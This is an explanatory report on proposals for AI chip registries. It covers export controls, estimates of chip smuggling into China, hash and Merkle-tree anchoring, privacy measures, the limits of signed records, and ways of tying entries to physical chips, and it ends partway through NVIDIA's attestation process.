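# Blockchain registries for AI chips: what they can prove about provenance, and why they cannot control supply

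## What problem would a chip registry solve?

A chip registry is a list of individual AI chips that records the identity, maker, holder and declared location of each. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The United States restricts sales of the most capable ones, chiefly to China, but large numbers have still reached China. Researchers and policy groups have proposed registries since at least 2023, mostly to detect when a chip leaves its authorised buyer. A few proposals would put the list, or cryptographic fingerprints of it, on a blockchain so that nobody could change it without being noticed.

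### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, describes its strategy as "fabless" in its annual report for fiscal 2026, meaning that outside companies carry out every phase of manufacturing. The wafers come from foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies. NVIDIA's foundries include TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. A finished wafer carries dozens of large processor dies. Before the wafer is cut, test equipment probes each die and maps which ones work and which are faulty. This map is usually the earliest record that identifies an individual die.

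The processor die needs fast memory close by, so it shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which NVIDIA buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one working unit. NVIDIA uses CoWoS, a packaging technology that TSMC developed. What buyers call "an H100" doesn't exist until this step. Its parts come from separate companies and have separate histories, so a registry that began at packaging would miss a die that disappeared on the way there.

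Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle later assembly and testing, and server makers build the boards into complete machines. A large cloud company may buy in bulk, while a smaller customer may go through a distributor and then a reseller. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so it may invoice a company that will never run the chip.

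| Stage | Who holds the part | Records that normally exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Lot and wafer numbers, process history |
| Wafer test | Foundry or test contractor | Map of working dies on each wafer |
| Memory | Memory maker, then packager | Memory lot numbers, delivery papers |
| Advanced packaging, final test | Foundry or packaging contractor | Package marking, test results |
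| Board assembly | Contract manufacturer | Board serial number, parts list |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Server serial number, invoice, warranty file |
| Distribution and resale | Distributor, integrator or reseller | Invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations, any export licence |
| Use | Data-centre operator | Equipment inventory, customer files |

Records are sparser towards the bottom of the table. Factories track parts closely for commercial reasons, since a fault in the field may trace back to one bad wafer. Once a server leaves its first buyer, the paperwork tends to describe whole consignments rather than individual machines, and each seller keeps its own records. A server's external serial number is also easy to copy. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites press reports that smugglers have put duplicated labels on other servers before an inspection.

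### Export controls and diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, decides who needs a licence to ship these chips. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the United States has required a licence for the highest-performance chips since 2022 and has refused it by default for exports to China. The government widened the restrictions in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had developed to comply with the earlier rules. A January 2026 regulation, described by the Council on Foreign Relations, opened the way to some sales to China below set performance thresholds, and capped the volume of each product at half of what the exporter ships to US customers for domestic use. By the time of its annual report that February, NVIDIA had earned no revenue from the H200 chips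 that it could now sell under licence. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Before it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and anywhere in the world if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing to companies from the restricted countries.

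Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a person or place that its authorisation does not cover. The first sale may look regular, with a real invoice and a buyer in a permitted country. The breach occurs when that buyer passes the chip on. The registry proposals therefore concentrate on transfers after the first sale, which the exporter's own papers do not record.

A list of chips and their locations would not detect remote access. A Chinese company that rents computing time in a Malaysian data centre receives no chip, and every machine in the building may be at its recorded location. The November 2026 rule addresses this through customer records. Exporters must obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its clients. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that if a data centre doesn't supply enough information, that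 is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. US-headquartered recipients in the five added countries are exempt from the new licence requirement but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These monthly reports are perhaps the closest thing in current US rules to what a registry would collect, though they cover a narrow and arguably the least suspect group of buyers.

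### How many chips are missing

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI data research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025 (90% interval), with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China and about 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not rented computing.

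Nobody counted these chips, and the range is wide because of how Epoch AI estimated their number. It made two separate estimates. One starts from the export side, with a database of diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations during 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for around nine-tenths of that. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore lowers the total to allow for false or overstated claims, then raises it to account for undetected diversion.

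Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's export-side estimate comes from scaling up the alleged cases by an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median rate of 25%, with an interval from 10% to 80% (a footnote in the same report gives the upper end as 60%). If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply a real total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. Discounting doubtful cases lowers both figures, and the final estimate has a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, on the reasoning that catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier deals as well.

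The other estimate starts inside China, where reselling controlled chips is legal and dealers have to advertise to some degree. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one sells. Both inputs are uncertain, with an interval of 20 to 200 for the number of dealers in 2025 and about 200 to 12,000 chips for a typical dealer's annual volume. Epoch AI then adjusts for buyers who arrange their own imports without a dealer, which gives a median of 700,000 and an upper end of 2.3 million. The published range blends the two estimates, with more weight on the export side.

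Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. However, the dealer half of Epoch AI's model closely follows the CNAS method, and a third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, so their agreement is weak evidence that the shared assumptions are right.

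An analysis from September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though mismatched trade statistics can have more ordinary causes. These totals suggest that servers crossed a border without a matching declaration, but they cannot show which servers they were, who first bought them or who last acknowledged having them. A registry is supposed to supply that information.

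### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

The blockchain proposals use fairly few technical terms, and one imaginary record is enough to explain them: "Packager P delivered unit 7F31 to board maker B on 3 March."

A standard hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing "3 March" to "4 March" in the record produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first. Someone who noted the hash in March can therefore check in December whether a record is still the original. The hash alone does not disclose the record, but anyone who can guess the contents can confirm the guess by hashing it.

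The packager signs a record digitally by using a secret key to compute a signature over it. Anyone with the matching public key, which the packager publishes, can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact record. The signature would be valid even if the record described a delivery that never took place.

A ledger is a record in which new entries are added in order and old ones are never removed. One common way to enforce this is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry invalidates every hash that follows. But someone who holds the only copy could alter an entry, recompute all the later hashes and present the result as genuine.

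A blockchain addresses that weakness by keeping copies of a ledger on many computers, which agree on each new entry under fixed rules. If someone rewrote the copy on one machine, it would conflict with the others. Anyone may read and join a public blockchain, while only approved organisations may read or write to a permissioned ledger, which suits companies that do not want competitors to see their shipments. In the semiconductor field, *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) follows earlier work on permissioned ledgers for electronic parts and deals with chiplets, small dies that a packager combines into a larger device. In its design, only manufacturers may register a type of device. They then register each individual device, and the ledger stores a hash of the device's identifier instead of the identifier itself.

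In a lighter arrangement called anchoring, the registry's operator keeps the records private, computes one hash over a batch, such as a day's transfers, and publishes only that hash on a public blockchain. An auditor who later receives the batch can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the records existed in this form no later than the date of publication, but not that they were true or that the operator included every transfer.

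Provenance is the documented history of an object from its manufacture to its present holder. *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (2020), which concerns data and models rather than hardware, recommends recording provenance on a blockchain where the parties need trust, because a blockchain removes the need for a middleman and its entries cannot be changed. Both advantages concern a record after someone has written it, and most people who have proposed chip registries were content to have a middleman.

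### Where the registry idea came from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early and unusually complete design, the "chip-owner directory". Shavit mainly wanted governments to be able to verify that nobody was training AI models in breach of agreed rules, and smuggling was a side issue. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips for traces of forbidden training. They would need a complete list of chips to sample from, because an owner could otherwise evade inspection by keeping a secret stockpile.

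The directory would begin at the foundry, where monitors would count the chips produced. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could then make suitable chips. Wafers, and later the separate dies, would move between holders by secure and verifiable transport, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique identifier to that owner, and later entries would record resale and damage. Shavit proposed that an international consortium of governments, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, do this work, and allowed an exemption for the small share of chips that individuals buy.

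A list of chips is useful even without special hardware, because inspectors can check a random sample of it. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing from their declared locations, and inspectors ask to see *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 3% missing, a sample of 100 gives a chance of about 95%. Larger samples would also let inspectors estimate the missing share, so Epoch AI's borrowed detection rate would matter much less. The calculation assumes that the missing chips are on the list and that inspectors can tell the right chip from a substitute, and neither assumption is safe.

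Shavit used hashes elsewhere in the design to let developers commit to a description of a training run without disclosing it. The directory is a list that all parties trust, and Shavit did not call for putting it on a blockchain.

The export-control version of the idea took shape in the same year. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) treated smuggling as a predictable result of strong Chinese demand and a ban on legal imports. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites that paper and Shavit's work when it describes its own "international AI chip registry". Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to "a ledger" that auditors could search for diversion and use to assign liability. "Ledger" seems to have its ordinary bookkeeping sense here, since the passage doesn't specify a blockchain or any other technology. The passage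 also leaves open who would run the registry, though it says that policymakers could require the reports and that foundries, assembly firms and cloud providers could help track the chips.

Each chip in a registry would need a physical identifier, and *Computing Power* describes how to add one cheaply without harming the chip as "an open question". A foundry might also fail to register some of the chips it makes. The paper calls these "ghost chips", by analogy with untraceable home-made guns, and considers them unlikely in practice. It suggests detecting them with instruments on the manufacturing equipment or by scrutinizing material purchases. It also warns that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a worldwide record of who owns computing power, and says this risk should be addressed before anyone builds the registry.

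*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, turned the idea into a proposal for a registry run by one national agency, BIS. Manufacturers would register their high-end chips, and owners would report transfers. Convergence Analysis thought registration would be manageable, because the government would have to deal with only two or three American vendors, but that transfer reporting would be much harder. US law had precedents for making American organisations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for sales between two foreign companies. To cover those sales, the US would have to extend its rules on foreign products made with US technology and threaten to cut off companies that refused, probably over the objections of allies. BIS was also short of money to do this work. The proposal's summary describes on-chip security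 features as difficult to implement and likely to be bypassed, and it does not mention blockchain.

The difficulty with foreign resale is serious because most diversion happens at that point. A registry that recorded manufacture well but missed later resales would have good data mainly on chips that had not been diverted.

Later proposals mostly keep the central record-keeper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and update the entry at every sale. It rates this as highly feasible and achievable in under a year, which seems plausible for building the database but optimistic for getting foreign owners to enter accurate information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry of production volumes, specifications and sales, under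 an internationally coordinated body. Unlike the others, it suggests that the system "could incorporate digital tools such as blockchain-based chip serialization". The blockchain would be optional, and the registry would not control exports itself but would supply warnings to the authorities that do.

All of these schemes would also start with many chips already in use. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of AI chips in use in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, that stock was something like 20 million, and owners would have to declare it after the fact. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) favours a registry with mandatory reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning, but warns that developers could combine new, registered chips with older, unregistered ones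 to pass a legal limit on computing power without the regulator's knowledge.

Any chip registry, with or without a blockchain, raises two questions. The first is whether it can show where chips went, since smugglers have a strong incentive to report nothing or to lie. The second is whether it can affect who makes the chips and who gets them, since a few companies largely decide both before there is a transfer to record.

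## How would a blockchain-anchored registry record a chip's life?

A registry that follows chips beyond their first sale has to record everything that can happen to them. Such a registry usually treats a chip's life as a series of events, and the company responsible for each event reports and signs it. Published ledger designs for electronics cover parts of this life, and together they suggest a workable set of events for an AI accelerator.

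### Events from wafer test to destruction

Every event record would include an event number and type, the identifiers of the parts, the date and place, the signer's identity and signature, and the hash of the previous event for each part. The hashes link the events, so an auditor could start from a server in a data centre and work back to the wafers. The remaining fields would depend on the event.

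| Event | Additional fields | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment at wafer test | Product type, lot and wafer number, position on the wafer, test result | Foundry or test contractor |
| Packaging | Processor dies and memory stacks used, parts scrapped, new package identifier, final test result | Packager |
| Assembly into a board or server | Packages or boards used, new serial number | Contract manufacturer or server maker |
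| Transfer | Sender, receiver, declared destination and use, export licence, condition on arrival | Sender and receiver |
| Installation | Data-centre address, position in the building | Operator |
| Repair | Parts removed, parts fitted, fault, destination of the removed parts | Repairer and owner |
| Resale | Same as a transfer, with any new licence and the new location | Seller and buyer |
| Destruction | Method, hash of photographs or a scrap certificate | Owner and witness |

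Enrolment takes place at wafer test because that is when the foundry first knows which dies work. A die has no package to print on at this stage, so its identifier would be its wafer number and position, or a number that the foundry sets permanently in the circuit. The foundry would have to enrol faulty dies as well, because otherwise a working die could leave the plant as scrap and never appear in the registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a coarser record, in which chipmakers log each batch of wafers and inspectors compare the log with factory output and shipping data. That would help establish how much a plant made, but it could not identify a particular chip in a server. *BlindMarket* (2026) uses a blockchain to trace reusable blocks of chip design before any wafer exists. This could help designers protect their work, but it is of little use for finding a physical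 chip.

Packaging is harder to represent, because several recorded objects become one new object. GS1, the organisation behind bar-code standards, has an event type for this called TransformationEvent, which lists the inputs a process consumed and the outputs it produced. *OreProof* (Hrabar, Arshadi Soufiani and colleagues, 2026) used it to represent refining in a prototype traceability system for gold. For an accelerator, the inputs would be the processor dies and memory stacks, and the output would be the package. The registry would then mark the dies as used, and a record listing one of them as an input to a second package would conflict with the first record.

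The package also needs an identifier. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) derives a circuit board's identifier by hashing the identifiers of all its chips, then derives a finished device's identifier from those of its boards. A packager could do the same one level down, with dies and memory stacks. If someone replaced a component, the package's identifier would no longer match its list of parts. This method requires an identifier for every memory stack, but a memory maker may supply only a lot number. Hrabar and colleagues faced a similar problem with blended ore, and their rule was to record an unknown source as unknown instead of inferring one. A chip registry would benefit from the same rule.

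In *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance*, a transfer needs two signatures. The sender signs an entry that names the receiver and lists the parts, but ownership does not pass until the receiver signs to confirm delivery. This is meant to address theft in transit. The receiver also reads each chip's identifier, looks up its hash, and treats the chip as suspicious if the hash is missing. In the scheme of Balla and colleagues, only the current owner signs and the new owner has to be enrolled, so a company could become the recorded owner of chips it never received. The two-signature rule seems clearly better for export control, because one identified company is answerable for each chip at any moment. If a seller ships to an unregistered buyer, the seller cannot get the second signature, and the chip stays in the seller's name.

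Registries designed to stop counterfeiting handle repairs poorly. Balla and colleagues want to prevent dealers from selling recycled chips as new, so their software never lets a chip be reassigned from one circuit board to another. It also refuses to transfer a chip that someone has reported as defective. Under these rules, a data-centre operator could not record returning a failed accelerator to its maker or moving a working one out of a broken server. A registry for AI chips would need a repair event that records what the repairer removed, what replaced it and where the removed part went. If the destination were not recorded, an operator could report working accelerators as failures and sell them.

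Resale matters most for diversion, and the published designs cover it unevenly. In the reward-based framework, a chip's recorded life ends when it reaches a system integrator or end user, and end users need not take part. Balla and colleagues give a more complete example, which follows one chip from enrolment through 15 versions of its record and seven owners. The last entry is a transfer to a recycler, however, and the design has no separate event for destruction. A registry would need one, because nobody will look for a chip whose owner has falsely declared it destroyed. The table includes a witness for the same reason.

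### Batches, trees and published roots

To compute the single hash that it publishes for each batch, the operator of an anchored registry builds a Merkle tree. The bottom row of the tree contains one hash for each event. The operator joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives a second row half as long, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This last hash is called the root. For four events A, B, C and D, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings:

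root = H( H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ) ‖ H( H(C) ‖ H(D) ) )

Suppose event C is the delivery of unit 7F31 from packager P to board maker B, and the board maker wants to show an auditor that the registry recorded it. The board maker supplies the event and two hashes, H(D) and H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ). The auditor hashes C, combines the result with H(D), combines that with the second hash, and compares the final result with the root on the blockchain. If they match, C was in the batch. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree above the bottom row, so doubling the number of events adds only one hash.

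Suppose that manufacturers make 5 million accelerators a year and that each one has 12 events: enrolment, packaging, two assemblies, four transfers on the way to the data centre, installation, one repair, one resale and destruction. Once chips are leaving service as fast as new ones enter it, the registry receives 60 million events a year, or about 1.9 a second. An hourly batch holds about 6,850 events. A tree with 12 levels has room for only 4,096, so the batch needs 13 levels. An inclusion proof therefore needs 13 hashes, or 416 bytes at 32 bytes each. The operator publishes 8,760 roots a year, which total about 280 kilobytes.

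More detailed records would not change this much. If each package contained eight memory stacks and the registry recorded the enrolment and delivery of each stack, each accelerator would have 28 events instead of 12. The hourly batch would grow to about 16,000 events, and a proof would need 14 hashes. The records would also need little storage. A record in the format of Balla and colleagues takes 714 bytes, more than a third of which is the owner's digital signature, so 60 million events a year would fill about 43 gigabytes, a small fraction of an ordinary disk.

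Public blockchains could probably handle the events even without batching. *Orchestrating Product Provenance Story* (Suhail, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) gives rates of 7 transactions a second for Bitcoin and 15 for Ethereum. Both exceed the 1.9 events a second a chip registry would need, although the registry would take up an eighth of Ethereum's capacity. Hrabar and colleagues tested recording with and without batching on a public test network. When they wrote each event to the blockchain separately, and each step had to wait for the one before, the system recorded 0.665 events a second. When they grouped 2,000 events under four roots, it recorded 139 a second, about 70 times the rate a chip registry would need. That run lasted only 14.4 seconds, including 13.6 spent waiting for the blockchain to confirm the roots, so it is weak evidence about years of operation.

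Ledger capacity is therefore not the constraint. This is consistent with *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates chip registries in general as feasible in the near term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

Batching has drawbacks. Until the operator publishes the next root, it can alter or drop an event unnoticed, and with hourly batches that window lasts up to an hour. An inclusion proof also does not show that an event is the latest one for a chip. A dealer who bought a chip in March and sold it in June could still present a valid proof of the March purchase in December. To address this, the operator could keep a second tree with exactly one entry per chip, giving its current status, and publish both roots together. For 20 million chips, a proof from this second tree would need 25 hashes.

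The published roots must also remain available for as long as the chips are in use, and public ledgers do not guarantee this. Hrabar and colleagues report that part of the blockchain system they relied on was due to shut down on 1 July 2026, which would force them to move to another. Suhail and colleagues chose the IOTA ledger for their electronics design. IOTA lets participants discard old transactions to save space, and users who need the full history have to keep it on special servers. A chip registry's operators would be wise to publish its roots in more than one place and give auditors their own copies.

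### What the prototypes tested

Researchers have tested these designs in software and on small computers, but not in a working semiconductor supply chain. Balla and colleagues wrote two versions of their design. One is an interactive Python program that simulates the exchanges between chip owners and a computer on the network. The other runs on Ethereum and represents each chip as a non-fungible token, a unique blockchain entry with one recorded owner. They compared the design's features and record sizes with those of five earlier chip ledgers, and found that three of those ledgers did not track the stage of production. They argue from the design's rules that it resists counterfeiting, but they ran no experiment in which anyone tried to cheat.

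The reward-based framework has a working permissioned ledger on four nodes, each in its own software container, but most of its evaluation concerns a scoring system for the companies that use the ledger. When a part passes its buyer's inspection, every company that sold it gains points equal to the price it charged. When a part is reported as defective, a trusted authority reviews the report, and if it agrees, the sellers' scores are divided by a penalty factor. The simulation ran 1 million transactions among 1,700 imaginary companies. In a separate experiment, some companies behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then raised their rate of defective parts from 0.1% to 0.15% or 0.2%. They ended with roughly the same scores as companies that had the higher rate from the start, so their early good record gave them no lasting advantage.

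Suhail and colleagues, who use a mobile phone as their example, measured how long it takes to write and read records on IOTA, a ledger that links each new transaction to two earlier ones instead of grouping transactions into a chain of blocks. On a desktop computer, writing a record took a median of about 12 seconds when the computer did the required calculation itself and 17 seconds when a remote machine did it. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer that stood in for a shipment sensor, writing took 23 seconds on average. These delays are harmless for freight that spends days in transit. At the time, IOTA also depended on a central coordinator to confirm transactions, and Suhail and colleagues acknowledged that the ledger could stop if the coordinator failed.

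All three electronics designs mainly address fake, defective or tampered parts. *SPOQchain* (2024), which pairs a blockchain with physical fingerprints of the product, is also meant to protect against counterfeits. This limits what we can learn from them about diversion. Someone who buys a counterfeit chip has been cheated and has a reason to check the record and complain, whereas someone who buys a smuggled accelerator usually gets a genuine, working product and wants the sale to stay hidden.

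Under the scoring system, a smuggler who sells genuine accelerators would never receive a defect report, and each sale would raise the smuggler's score by the price of the chips. The framework also leaves wash trading for future work, so a group of related shell companies could build up excellent scores by selling the same goods to one another before diverting any chips.

### Hiding customers and volumes

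A complete registry would contain information that companies guard closely. Enrolment and packaging events would reveal the foundry's yield, the share of dies that work. Transfers would show who buys how many chips and when. Competitors could use these records to estimate a rival's costs, and investors could use them to predict quarterly sales.

Hashing alone does not keep a record secret if outsiders can guess its contents. If a record contained only a buyer and a quantity, 500 possible buyers and quantities up to 10,000 would give 5 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could try in seconds. The standard remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the record before hashing. The resulting hash is a commitment, which fixes the record's contents without disclosing them. The record's owner can later give the record and the salt to an auditor, who hashes them again and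 checks that the result matches the commitment.

The published chip designs hide less than their descriptions suggest. The reward-based framework assumes that only someone with the device can learn the identifier behind its hash, but this would not be true of sequential serial numbers. Balla and colleagues hash the markings on the package, which on many products consist of a model name and a date code. Their record also leaves the owner's public identifier and the production stage readable. Anyone who learned which company was behind an identifier, perhaps by buying a single chip from it, could count the rest of its stock.

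Anchoring avoids these problems with outsiders, since only the root is public. But the operator, and anyone who breaks into its database, can still read everything. American companies might accept this if the operator were BIS, since they already file export paperwork with the US government. A foreign cloud company or regulator would have more reason to object.

Suhail and colleagues leave each company in charge of its own data. Each company publishes records in an encrypted channel and gives keys to the partners it chooses. It can cut off a partner by changing the key, or share only part of a channel, such as sales figures without customer names. But to trace a product, an auditor has to work back from the retailer's channel to the warehouse's, the manufacturer's and the supplier's. The trace stops at the first company that withholds its key, and a company involved in diversion would probably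 withhold it.

Another approach is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a committed value meets a condition without disclosing the value. Hrabar and colleagues implemented proofs that gold's origin was on an approved list and that its purity exceeded a minimum. They found that outsiders could read the trading partners, purity and refining yield from the blockchain in the earlier version, but not prices. The new version exposed none of these four types of confidential information.

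A chip exporter could use similar proofs to show that each buyer was on an authorised list. A more ambitious proof could show compliance with the January 2026 US rule that caps some sales to China at half of an exporter's domestic shipments. The exporter would commit to both totals and prove that the China total was no more than half of the domestic one, without publishing either. BIS could ask for the figures, so such proofs would be most useful for convincing parties with no right to see them, such as allied governments. A proof would still be mathematically valid if the underlying records were false, for example if an exporter listed a Chinese buyer as Malaysian.

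Hrabar and colleagues stress that their result covers only information that someone could read or calculate directly from the public data, not what an observer might infer from timing, batch sizes, repeated shipments or outside knowledge. Such inferences are a considerable risk for AI chips because a few companies account for most of the volume. In the gold prototype, each root appears with the event type and the identity and role of the company that submitted it. If a packager published its own roots this way, competitors could see when it was busy. A burst of transfers from one server maker, followed a day later by a burst of receipts from one cloud company, would suggest a large delivery even if every name and quantity were hidden.

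Inclusion proofs also reveal roughly how many events a batch contains. In the worked example, anyone who received a proof with 13 hashes would know that the batch held between 4,097 and 8,192 events. The operator could prevent most of this disclosure by combining all companies' events in one tree, publishing a root every hour even if nothing had happened, and adding dummy entries to keep every tree the same size. Because the data volumes are small, these precautions would cost little. They would not conceal the physical shipments, which also leave traces in customs statistics and freight records.

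### What an entry proves

Packager P and board maker B have both signed the record of unit 7F31's delivery, an hourly batch included the record, and the batch's root is on a public blockchain. An auditor who checks all of this can conclude that someone with P's secret key and someone with B's secret key had signed this exact statement by the time the root was published.

The delivery may never have happened. P and B may both have lied, or an employee or thief may have used one of the keys. The companies could also sign a record in June and date it 3 March, and the blockchain would show only that the record existed by June. A three-month gap between the stated date and the first published root would be a good reason to investigate, but slow paperwork could also explain it. The entry also doesn't connect the name "7F31" to a particular piece of silicon. That connection depends on device keys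 or physical fingerprints in the chip.

This gap between a statement and the fact it describes is called the oracle problem. An oracle is any person or device that supplies a ledger with information about the outside world. A blockchain can check signatures and the order of entries because these are digital, but it can't check what is in a crate. Suhail and colleagues discuss the same problem as "garbage in, garbage out" and suggest several partial remedies, including a record at every step, confirmation by both buyer and seller, and signatures that a company cannot later disown.

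Confirmation by both sides works well when their interests conflict. A board maker that has paid for 1,000 packages and received 990 will not sign for 1,000. But when chips are being diverted, the two sides often want the same false record. A front company in a permitted country can sign for a shipment, declare the chips installed at a real address and send them on to China, and the ledger will still contain a complete history with valid signatures. Suhail and colleagues treat colluding users as out of scope.

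Sensors can replace some human statements, but their records can also mislead. A tracker on a crate records where the crate went, but someone may have emptied it first. Suhail and colleagues also note that an attacker could tamper with a sensor to produce false readings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies more on inspectors, who would make regular and surprise visits and compare registry entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. It warns that without credible checks of this kind, a custody-tracking system could become "symbolic rather than operational".

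Signed records still make lying riskier for some companies. If a large server maker signed a false receipt, prosecutors would have durable evidence against a business with assets, employees and other export licences to lose. The same evidence would matter much less to a shell company set up for a single shipment and dissolved before any inspection.

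## How can an entry be tied to one physical chip?

Suppose an inspector finds an accelerator at board maker B and wants to know whether it is unit 7F31. The inspector needs a feature that no other chip shares. The table lists six candidates, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order of the last three is debatable, because researchers have tested fingerprints much less than keys.

| Means | Who creates it | Who can check it | Power needed? | What copying or moving it takes |
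|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Packager, board maker or server maker | Anyone who can see it | No | A printer, or removal of the label |
| Serial number in firmware | Board maker or server maker | Anyone who can run software on the machine | Yes | Rewriting the stored number or faking the report |
| Identifier fused into the die | Chip manufacturer | Anyone who can run software on the machine | Yes | Faking the report, since the number itself stays in the die |
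| Device key with a certificate | Chip manufacturer | Anyone with the manufacturer's root certificate and a connection to the chip | Yes | Getting the secret key out of the chip |
| Physical unclonable function | Chance variation in a purpose-built circuit, which the manufacturer records | Whoever holds the recorded responses | Yes | An accurate physical copy or mathematical model of the circuit |
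| Measured hardware fingerprint | Chance variation in ordinary circuits, which anyone with access can record | Whoever holds the recorded measurements | Yes | A fast and accurate simulation of the chip |

### Labels and stored numbers

Only the printed label can be read when a chip has no power, such as on a shelf or in a box at a border. The label is good enough to catch honest mistakes, such as a pallet sent to the wrong customer, but it is poor evidence against smugglers. They can print a copy or move the original to another machine, as people in the Super Micro smuggling case allegedly did.

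Board and server makers also store serial numbers electronically, usually in a small memory chip. An operator can read thousands of them in minutes without opening a server, which is convenient for a stock count. But the operator also controls the computer that reports the numbers, and could change the report or, if the board allows it, rewrite the stored numbers.

NVIDIA's GPUs, the processors in its accelerators, have a partial defence. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU checks its firmware for NVIDIA's signature at start-up, so an attacker cannot simply load an altered version. This protects the code inside the GPU, but not a serial number that has already passed to software the operator controls.

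An identifier fused into the die is harder to change. The manufacturer stores the number by permanently altering a row of tiny circuit elements called fuses, so it stays with the die when someone moves the die to another board or replaces the firmware. But the number isn't secret, and anyone who has read it once can repeat it. An operator could program a server to report the number of a GPU that left the building months ago. The inspector therefore needs evidence that the reply comes from the chip with that number, and the usual way to get it is a device key.

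### Challenging a device key

A device key is a secret key inside the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which covers its B200 and B300 systems, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. The matching public key appears in a certificate, signed by NVIDIA, stating that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. If the packager put a hash of this certificate in the entry for unit 7F31, an auditor could later challenge a chip to show that it holds the matching secret key.

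Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it runs. Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100, partly by modifying the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the process is identical for a single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. One challenge works as follows:

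1. The auditor's software, called the verifier, generates a random number and sends it to the GPU through the driver. This number, or nonce, ensures that the reply is new. A sample in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* is 256 bits long, so nobody could guess it and prepare a reply in advance.
2. The GPU produces a report that contains the nonce and 64 records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derived at start-up.
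3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The first contains the public attestation key, and the device's permanent identity key has signed it. The second is the identity certificate for this particular GPU. The remaining three lead from NVIDIA's provisioning authority, through a certificate for the model, to NVIDIA's root certificate.
4. The driver supplies the last three certificates, and someone may have tampered with it. The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It then checks every signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
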